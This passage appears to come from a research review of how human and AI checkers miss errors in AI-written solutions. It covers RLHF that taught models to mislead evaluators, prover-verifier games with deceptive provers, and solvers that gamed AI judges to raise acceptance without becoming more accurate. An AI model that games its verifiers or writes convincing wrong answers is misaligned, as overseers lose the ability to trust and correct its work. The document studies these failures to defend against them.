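The clearest evidence that presentation can hide errors comes from a study in which the text stayed the same. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had AI models mark the key facts in a question and the places in their solution that used those facts. Readers then saw each fact and its matching phrase in the same color. The researchers hoped this would make solutions easier to check.

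Researchers collected 120 highlighted solutions to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, half of them wrong, and made a second copy of each without the highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to see only highlighted solutions or only plain ones. Each student judged ten solutions and had at most two minutes for each.

| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |
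| Correct answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Average time per solution | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Highlighting lowered the catch rate by 17 percentage points. Judging by the reported spread of scores, and assuming groups of about equal size, chance would rarely produce a drop this large but could easily produce the 6-point gain on correct answers.

The coloring is the remaining explanation for the gap between the groups. Both groups judged the same solutions, so the difficulty of the errors cannot explain it, and random assignment should have spread shared blind spots about evenly. The coloring shows readers which facts the model marked as important and suggests that the solution used them properly. In the solar-installation example, a model could have put the problem's "$10 per square foot" and the student's mistaken "100x" in the same color, which would make the copying error look like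 a careful reference.

The highlights may also have had their effect by making people hurry. Students spent about a quarter less time on highlighted solutions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of following the colors from the effect of checking less. The practical result is the same, because readers who think a highlighted solution has already been partly checked will check it less themselves.

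Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlighting would still improve overall accuracy in ordinary use, because models are usually right. If 100 out of 1,000 solutions were wrong, then at the rates in the table, readers would judge about 815 solutions correctly with highlights and 782 without them. But they would also accept 45 wrong solutions with highlights, compared with 28 without them. Someone who relies on checking to keep errors out should therefore prefer solutions without highlights.

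### People who answer before hearing the AI's argument

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded each participant's answer and confidence before they heard from an AI assistant, to see who changed their minds. In the main design, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Participants could revise their answers afterwards.

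The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record, and the fifth measured its influence. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with a previously accurate assistant 67% of the time and with one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48% of the time, which was not a reliable difference. People evidently could not tell from the arguments alone that the assistant had been wrong.

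This design is well suited to studying persuasion because if someone gives the right answer and then abandons it after hearing the assistant's argument, a shared blind spot can't explain the change. In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues found that full conversations were much more persuasive than a one-line message naming an answer, so people were responding to more than the assistant's choice of answer.

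The assistant sometimes argued for the right answer in the final conversation, so these percentages are not false-acceptance rates. People also found the questions confusing. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, and people have little reason to defend a guess. A verifier who has carefully solved a problem may be much harder to talk out of the answer. A conversational assistant can also respond to objections, unlike a written solution.

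### Expert readers

The participants in these experiments were students, recent graduates or online workers. Experts have also reviewed AI-written mathematics, but without the comparisons needed to detect inherited framing. *QED* (2026) describes an AI system for proving research-level theorems. An AI verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians from the relevant fields judged all 17 correct. This is encouraging evidence about the verifier, but with so small a sample, up to about 16% of the proofs it accepts could still be wrong. The review did not measure how often the mathematicians themselves miss errors, because nobody gave them proofs already known to be wrong.

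In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 proofs that an AI checker had flagged as wrong. They had the checker's written analysis as they worked. They overruled the checker on three proofs that it had faulted for leaving out a case. The theorem didn't require that case, although a longer human proof covered it. The experts were willing to reject a detailed argument, but we don't know whether they would have judged the other 26 proofs differently without the analysis.

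*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a trial that could include experts. It would randomly assign people with similar expertise to different ways of reviewing the same claims, with the same total time. The researchers would record which points each person challenged, what they checked and why they stopped. This record could show whether reviewers skip the steps that a solver treats as settled. However, the proposed trial has no group that judges claims without a supporting argument. Researchers would have to add such a group to learn how many errors experts miss because of the argument.

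## Training experiments that reward a solver for being accepted

In the experiments described so far, the checkers' verdicts did not affect the solver, but in AI training they often do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training may teach the model to write more wrong answers that people approve.

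### How approval can select for missed errors

The share of a solver's solutions that a verifier accepts is

acceptance rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f,

where a is the solver's accuracy, t is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. A solver can gain acceptance by getting more problems right, which raises a, or by making errors that the verifier misses, which raises f. A reward for acceptance doesn't distinguish between the two. If the correct answer is out of the solver's reach, raising f may be the only way to earn much more reward.

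In a hypothetical example, a solver writes 100 wrong solutions. Fifty contain obvious errors, which the verifier catches 90% of the time, and fifty contain subtle ones, which it catches 20% of the time. The verifier catches 55 of the wrong solutions and accepts 45, 40 of which contain subtle errors. If the developers train the solver to imitate accepted solutions, and its later errors have the same mix as those 45, the catch rate falls from 55% to 28%, even though nobody intended this and the verifier hasn't changed.

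Rewarding a solver for being accepted reinforces any error that the verifier misses, whatever the reason. If the verifier accepts more wrong solutions after training, that alone does not show that the solver has become more persuasive.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first well-known test with human checkers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

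The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for this task and once with a general one based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average.

| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training | Rise |
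|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The rises of 24.1% and 18.3% reported in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more wrong answers in each case. The models' accuracy barely changed.

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Since each reading question had two options, the model chose the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument changed. Harder questions therefore can't explain the rise, though they could explain Zhu and colleagues' result on preference training. Evaluators never saw the same question twice and did not know which version of the model they were judging. They also used the full three minutes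 for both versions, so they weren't reading the new arguments less carefully.

The reading result is therefore good evidence that one argument for a wrong answer can mislead people more than another. It doesn't show how many errors people would have caught without any argument, because no group saw the answers alone. The researchers also counted "not sure" as a rejection, so part of the rise may come from people who would otherwise have been undecided.

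After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. Before training, it had sometimes switched partway through an argument from defending one answer to defending the other.

The programming result is harder to attribute to persuasion, because the wrong programs themselves changed. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the starting model's usually failed the first test. In one example, only the starting model's program failed the student's tests, although it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so students had to rely more on testing.

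The researchers also trained models with rewards for being correct instead of for being approved. Accuracy then improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had when they rewarded approval. The problem therefore came from rewarding approval, not from further training alone.

### Missing text in the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) inspected the original study's code and reran part of the experiment. It found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model could therefore score how good an argument sounded but had almost no information for checking whether it was true.

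The model that wrote the arguments had a similar problem, because the code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. In their rerun, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time. Because the model could not learn to answer accurately, training could reward little except a convincing argument.

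They then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. (Their appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%.) The same kind of reward therefore taught the model to find correct answers when it was able to work them out.

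They also tried the newer model without restoring the missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full story. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared even without the full story. This conflicts with their summary, where they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. The change of model or the added reasoning must have mattered too, but they did not test those two changes separately.

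Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they don't know whether people would accept more or fewer wrong answers from the corrected model. They also did not retrain the programming model, or retrain the reading model with the task-specific reward. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that students found hard to read.

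Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article for every answer they rate, and that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. They also said that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other help in judging whether an argument was true, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never explains these choices. An appendix table in that paper does list the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but a reader could easily miss what this implies.

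The criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models by default, but it weakens the human results less. The evaluators could read the passage, yet they still accepted more wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge that had never seen the passage. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when a solver can't find the right answer and its judge can't check the facts.

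### Prover-verifier games

If training can make errors harder to catch, developers might also be able to train against that tendency. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They built on the "prover-verifier game" that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. One model, the prover or solver, should write solutions that the verifier accepts. The solutions should be correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the deceptive role ("sneaky" in the paper). The verifier is a much smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the solver's computing power.

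The training aims for a verifier with two properties, which real models can only approximate. Completeness means that the helpful solver's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from a solver trained to fool it.

The verifier gives a solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z), which is higher the more convincing it finds the solution. Let c be 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and let h be 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the deceptive role. A solution fits its role when c = h. The main reward rule first subtracts the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem, which gives V′, and then sets

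R = c × h × V′ if V′ is above zero, and R = −1 otherwise.

An unconvincing solution therefore always earns −1. A convincing solution earns a reward if it fits the role and a penalty if it doesn't. The second rule puts the role first:

R = V if c = h, and R = −2 otherwise.

The invented batch below shows what the same four solutions would earn in each role.

| Solution | Score V | Main rule, helpful | Main rule, deceptive | Second rule, helpful | Second rule, deceptive |
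|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Under the second rule, a deceptive solver gets a higher reward for an unconvincing wrong solution than for a convincing correct one. The main rule reverses this order, and it worked better in practice. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under the second rule the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognize errors.

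In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each, and then trained the solver in both roles against that verifier. They added the new deceptive solutions to the verifier's training examples for the next round, so the same trick was less likely to work again. They reset the models at the start of each round. Over successive rounds, the deceptive solver needed more training to find convincing errors.

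Training was unstable and produced poor solutions when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the solver's computing power. A verifier as large as the solver did not become harder to fool. The researchers had not tuned the settings for every size, so these limits may not apply generally.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, shows how the deceptive solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the deceptive solver correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. A verifier can catch the round 1 error by checking the arithmetic. The arithmetic in round 3 is correct, so a verifier can find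 the error only by comparing the solution with the problem, as in the solar-installation example.

### Whether people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors to test whether solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to check. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from every version of the solver.

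For comparison, the researchers trained another solver only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though they were often still correct. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones. With the prover-verifier game, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful solver's work about as well as the starting model's, even though the helpful solver got many more problems right.

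Solutions can become harder to check even when training rewards only correctness. The 45-second limit probably made checking harder still, because it is too short to read a long, confusing solution. The main results also combine false acceptances with false rejections, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from catching errors.

The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people became less accurate at judging them in later rounds, which suggests that people also miss errors that a small model misses. But the participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

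The researchers also tried a version without roles that rewarded the solver only for the verifier's score. They continued each round until the solver's accuracy fell below 20%. This version shows the selection problem most plainly, since the solver kept gaining approval while getting most answers wrong. Adding these failures to the verifier's training generally made the verifier harder to exploit in later rounds, but the pilot study found no clear improvement in people's judgments.

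### The accuracy cost of readable solutions

The game made the solver less accurate than training for correctness alone, a loss researchers call the "legibility tax". OpenAI reports that the game achieved half of the accuracy gain from correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with correctness-only training. At those rates, a user would get 20 more wrong answers per 100 problems, but the solutions would be easier to check. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the errors the checker would catch.

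The loss of accuracy may come from using the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution. A solver needs to explore and backtrack, while a reader wants a short, orderly explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its reasoning for readers. Kim and Lee tested this idea with a "translator" that had to keep the solver's answer and present it in a form that a small verifier could check.

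| Model | Accuracy on grade-school math |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Translator's versions of the solver's solutions | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

A translator that must defend whatever the solver says could easily become good at defending wrong answers. Kim and Lee's reward rule guards against this by penalizing an above-average verifier score when the solver's answer is wrong. They did not test the translations on people, so the table shows that the translator preserved accuracy but not that it made checking easier. In the ordinary game, the solver had no separate space for reasoning before it wrote its solution, which may explain some of the game's poor result.

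Evidence from models already in use is mixed. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave two weak models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, while one of the next most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first. The models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the comparison can't show that training for correctness made their reasoning less useful.

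### Training against an AI judge

Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI judges, which makes the selection problem easier to study. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer grade-school math problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the results. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated.

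The new errors also misled judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Adding judges helped less than one might expect because they tended to miss the same errors. But these judges could usually have solved the problems. Zhou calculates that if the original judge had worked out its answers independently and accepted only exact matches, it would have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. It accepted 72% when told to rework each problem and compare, with the proposed answer in view, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A tendency to miss the same errors can't explain a gap that large, so the proposed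 answer must have influenced the judge. This happened even though the solver's format suppressed step-by-step reasoning and left little room for argument.

When Zhou used these committed answers as the reward, training no longer produced errors that the judge accepted. This protection depends on the judge being able to solve the problems itself, which it may not be when the solver is much stronger.

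The experiment also exaggerates the danger for easy problems. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the solver's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. In the main experiment, the solver answered without step-by-step reasoning and was wrong about 80% of the time. That gave training many errors to select from, and the gap reached 74 percentage points. When the solver could reason, it got about 84% right and the gap was only 9 points. For capable models, the gap can be largest on problems they can't yet solve.

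A stricter judge reduces false acceptances but can also lead models to withhold answers they know. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models trained with AI judges learned 7 to 19 wrong answers that the judge had rewarded for every 100 training questions. With a much stricter threshold, they learned about one, but they withheld answers they knew on 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions.

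Judges that score each step of a solution can also reward wording instead of correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in training, describes a solver trained against such a judge. The solver lost 43% of its gain in reward when its solutions were rephrased, so that part of the gain came from wording. This is roughly what we would expect if the solver had learned to reassure its judge. Better training for the judge may not fix this. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), reinforcement learning improved a verifier's performance on proofs but did not make the solutions it accepted any more likely to have the right final answer.

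Developers often have no answer key for proofs, so they must rely on a verifier. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a proof writer with rewards based on an AI verifier's assessment. When asked to write and assess a proof in the same response, the writer tended to call its proof correct even when the separate verifier found faults. The developers therefore also rewarded accurate self-assessment, so that admitting a gap could bring a higher reward than hiding it. The verifier still judges whether the self-assessment is accurate, so a proof with a gap that the verifier misses can receive the full reward.

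## Measurements of AI verifiers on solutions from weaker and stronger models

Greater capability alone can also make a solver's errors harder to catch, even if nobody has trained the solver to win a verifier's approval. Zhu and colleagues found signs of this, but the models in their study made errors on different questions. Two larger studies from 2025 pair many AI solvers with many AI verifiers. Neither includes answer-only checking, so they can't show directly whether the solver's reasoning caused a miss, but they narrow down the possible explanations.

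### Fifteen models as solvers and verifiers

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Each of the 15 models served as both solver and verifier. Twelve benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, most of them about short passages.

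Each solver answered each problem 64 times, which showed how often it got that problem right. The researchers then picked eight of the 64 answers for the verifiers to judge, four correct and four wrong where possible. Each verifier saw the problem and the full written solution, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

Zhou and colleagues calculated catch rates only from problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, to avoid comparing errors on easy problems with errors on hard ones. For each problem, they randomly chose one wrong answer per solver, then repeated the random choice eight times and averaged the results.

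Verifiers caught a much smaller share of wrong solutions as the solvers got stronger. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same general pattern in all three subjects. Solver strength had less effect on how often verifiers accepted correct solutions. Most accepted more than 70% of them even when the solver was weak.

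A verifier helps a weak solver more than a strong one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o could remove more of the smaller model's errors.

Most of these models date from 2024 and the rest from 2025. Catch rates also fell as solvers got stronger in tests with two Qwen3 verifiers that reason at length before answering, and in tests that added the larger Qwen3-235B. Newer studies have tested verifiers from 2026, but none of those described here repeats the comparison between weak and strong solvers.

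### Consistent arguments with fewer surface errors

Zhou and colleagues think strong solvers' errors are harder to catch because their solutions contradict themselves less often. They had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These surface errors became rarer as the solvers improved. A strong solver more often makes one mistake early on, such as overlooking a case, and then reasons correctly from it.

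In one example, two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. There are 36 equally likely pairs. The sum is even if both numbers are odd (25 pairs) or both are 2 (one pair), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the one with an odd sum, and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction and worked out the correct answer. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people choose 2 and answered 25/36. When Qwen2.5-72B judged GPT-4o's solution, it repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted the answer.

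Qwen2.5-72B found the right answer when checking Llama's solution but missed the error in GPT-4o's, which looks like inherited framing. But Llama's solution had already listed the case in which both people choose 2. The verifier may have relied on the solution's list of cases both times, or it may tend to forget that case when it works alone. Qwen2.5-72B also answered the problem 64 times as a solver, so the researchers could check how often it made GPT-4o's mistake, but their discussion of the example doesn't mention this.

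### Verifiers that work out their own answer

The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they were judging, although the main instructions did not ask for this. This method fails when the verifier's own solution is wrong. One problem was to find the probability that two bags have the same contents after an exchange. Alice and Bob each start with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same color. The bags match if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution because its answer was different.

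Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read the reasoning behind GPT-4o's verdicts. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own reference solution. This helps to explain why verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions as the problems got harder.

The figure covers only false rejections, so it doesn't measure how often a verifier tried to solve the problem before accepting a wrong answer. The verifier could also see the solver's work when it wrote these reference solutions, so they weren't independent checks. Seeing a wrong solution can bias a model's own working toward the same mistake, an effect researchers call contextual drag.

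### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models from seven families, such as Llama3 and Qwen3, on nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku to social science. They wanted to know how much a verifier improves a solver's results if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. With unlimited attempts, the improvement approaches the measure described earlier, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. In terms of the solver's accuracy a and the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, t and f, this is

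verifier gain = a × t / [a × t + (1 − a) × f] − a.

In the invented example below, one verifier judges 100 solutions from each of two solvers.

| | Weaker solver | Stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 54 of 60 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 16 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Verdicts that are right | 78% | 80% |
| Accepted solutions that are correct | 54 of 70 (77.1%) | 76 of 92 (82.6%) |
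| Verifier gain | 17.1 points | 2.6 points |

The verifier is right slightly more often about the stronger solver's solutions, but it improves that solver's results much less because it misses most of the errors.

Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers, giving each solver up to ten attempts per problem. The formula assumes unlimited attempts and, as expected, predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three. Because of this assumption, it also ignores how many extra attempts are needed, so a verifier that rejects most correct solutions can still have a high gain.

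### When the solver and verifier are alike

Verifier gain was lowest when models judged their own solutions and highest when they judged solutions from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. These results support choosing a verifier from a different family than the solver, which other researchers have tested directly.

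Lu and colleagues measured similarity more precisely by converting each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They compared two models' embeddings for each problem and averaged the results. They found the link between similarity and false acceptance across 132 pairs of different models. The link also held when they measured similarity by how predictable the solver's text was to the verifier.

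They conclude that verifiers are biased toward solutions that resemble their own reasoning, but shared blind spots or solver strength could also explain the link between similarity and acceptance. Accurate models produce similar solutions partly because they are usually right, and their errors are harder to catch regardless of similarity.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged all the wrong answers that any of the six had given. Even after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each solver's errors passed, every model was more likely to accept its own errors than another model's. Neither general leniency nor solver strength can explain this. A model might favor its own way of answering, but it might also misread a scan when verifying for the same reason it did when solving.

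Many newer models also check their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has usually checked its solution once already, so it is unsurprising that a second check by the same model finds few of the remaining errors.

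Lu and colleagues' verifiers probably received the solver's written reasoning, though the paper isn't completely clear. In the main text, their input is the problem and the "solver answer", which could mean only the final answer. But the prompt in the appendix contains the solver's "response" and a question about whether the reasoning is sound and logical, which would make little sense if the verifier received only a number.

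### Verifying compared with solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the study mentioned earlier in which models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving. It also reports that giving the models explicit grading criteria made their verdicts more accurate.

When a problem has a single right answer, a model should be at least as accurate at verifying solutions as at solving the problem itself. It could ignore the solution it is given, solve the problem and accept only a matching answer, and its verdict would be right whenever its own answer was. Shared blind spots can't explain why a model does worse than this, because they would also lower its accuracy as a solver. Either the solution misled the model, or the model did less work because it had a solution to read. This argument doesn't apply to programming or proofs,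 where many solutions are correct.

The best evidence on newer models comes from tests on proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 11 models or model versions judged 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level that mathematicians had already assessed. The table shows five of these verifiers. For the last column, another model checked whether the verifier's explanation agreed with the mathematicians' notes.

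| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

These catch rates are probably lower than they would be for typical proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a smaller verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, but the differences between the verifiers are still informative. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate proofs, but it caught only about half as many invalid proofs. It also accepted far more of the valid ones, so at least part of the difference comes from GPT-5.5 being stricter.

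Kong and colleagues also compared proving and verifying on the same 31 doctoral-level problems. Better provers tended to catch more invalid proofs (a correlation of 0.78). They also tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), but with only 11 verifiers, the second correlation could be due to chance.

As a verifier, GPT-5.5 missed some kinds of error that it seldom made in its own proofs. Only two of its 94 failed proofs failed because the argument was incomplete or referred wrongly to an earlier step, but it accepted 25 invalid proofs with errors of this kind. This suggests that it would not have made some of the errors it missed. The evidence is indirect, because the category is broad and a model that rarely makes such errors could still make a particular one.

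Smaller models may know enough to catch errors that they miss. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares four open models with two leading ones on human-graded competition proofs. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of its earlier mistakes came from the prompts rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

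### Harder errors or more convincing writing

Zhou and colleagues tested every solver on the same problems, which rules out the explanation that strong solvers were failing on harder problems. Most verifiers' catch rates also showed no clear trend with problem difficulty. However, these results don't establish that strong solvers persuade verifiers to accept wrong answers.

However, two errors on the same problem can differ greatly in difficulty. In the primes example, a verifier can catch Llama's contradiction by reading the solution, but to catch GPT-4o's error it has to think of a case the solution doesn't mention. GPT-4o's solution would be harder to check than Llama's even if it were badly written. As in Zhu and colleagues' study, mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute to the pattern.

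Shared blind spots probably explain only some of the misses. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their accuracy as verifiers on those problems differed by about 10 percentage points. Being able to solve a problem was evidently not enough to recognize an error in another model's solution.

Zhou and colleagues also told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging the solution. Its catch rate still fell as the solvers got stronger. This doesn't rule out the possibility that the decline came only from reading the solution too early, because the solver's work was already in the prompt while the verifier wrote its own.

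A better test would hold the error fixed and vary only the writing. Researchers could take GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem and write a polished version and a clumsy one, both with the same steps, missing case and answer. If verifiers caught the error less often in the polished version, the writing would be the cause. If they caught it equally often in both, the low catch rate would come from the error or the argument. The test would also need the controls described earlier: an answer-only condition, the verifier's own attempt at each problem, repeated verdicts and a set of correct solutions.

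No published experiment seems to do all of this, but several do part of it. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) used a program to insert errors into 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models. In one version, they changed only the final answer to a nearby wrong number, leaving reasoning that still led to the right one. In another, they replaced the right answer with a wrong number everywhere it appeared, so the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer. Three AI verifiers judged every version.

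| Share of solutions accepted | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution, right final answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning agreed with the answer, even though these solutions contained more errors. Chance is very unlikely to explain either increase. The third verifier, a much smaller model, accepted fewer, so the effect does not hold for every verifier.

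This fits Zhou and colleagues' view that consistency makes errors harder to notice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of persuasive writing. When only the final answer is wrong, the rest of the solution points to the right one, and a verifier can spot the mismatch without doing any mathematics. Making the solution consistent removes that clue, so acceptance could rise even if the new reasoning had no persuasive effect. We can't separate the two effects without an answer-only condition.

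It is also worrying that changing a number in the middle of a solution had almost no effect on how often any of the verifiers accepted it (second row of the table). Even deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 percentage points. However, Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered numbers, so a lenient verifier could have treated some of the changes as harmless slips.

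Persuasive wording alone can raise the score an AI judge gives a wrong solution. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive remarks to wrong mathematics solutions without changing the mathematics, so the errors stayed the same. AI judges raised their scores by up to 8% on average. However, the experiment used older models and measured scores from 0 to 5 instead of verdicts. The added remarks were also unlike the tidy, consistent arguments of a strong solver.

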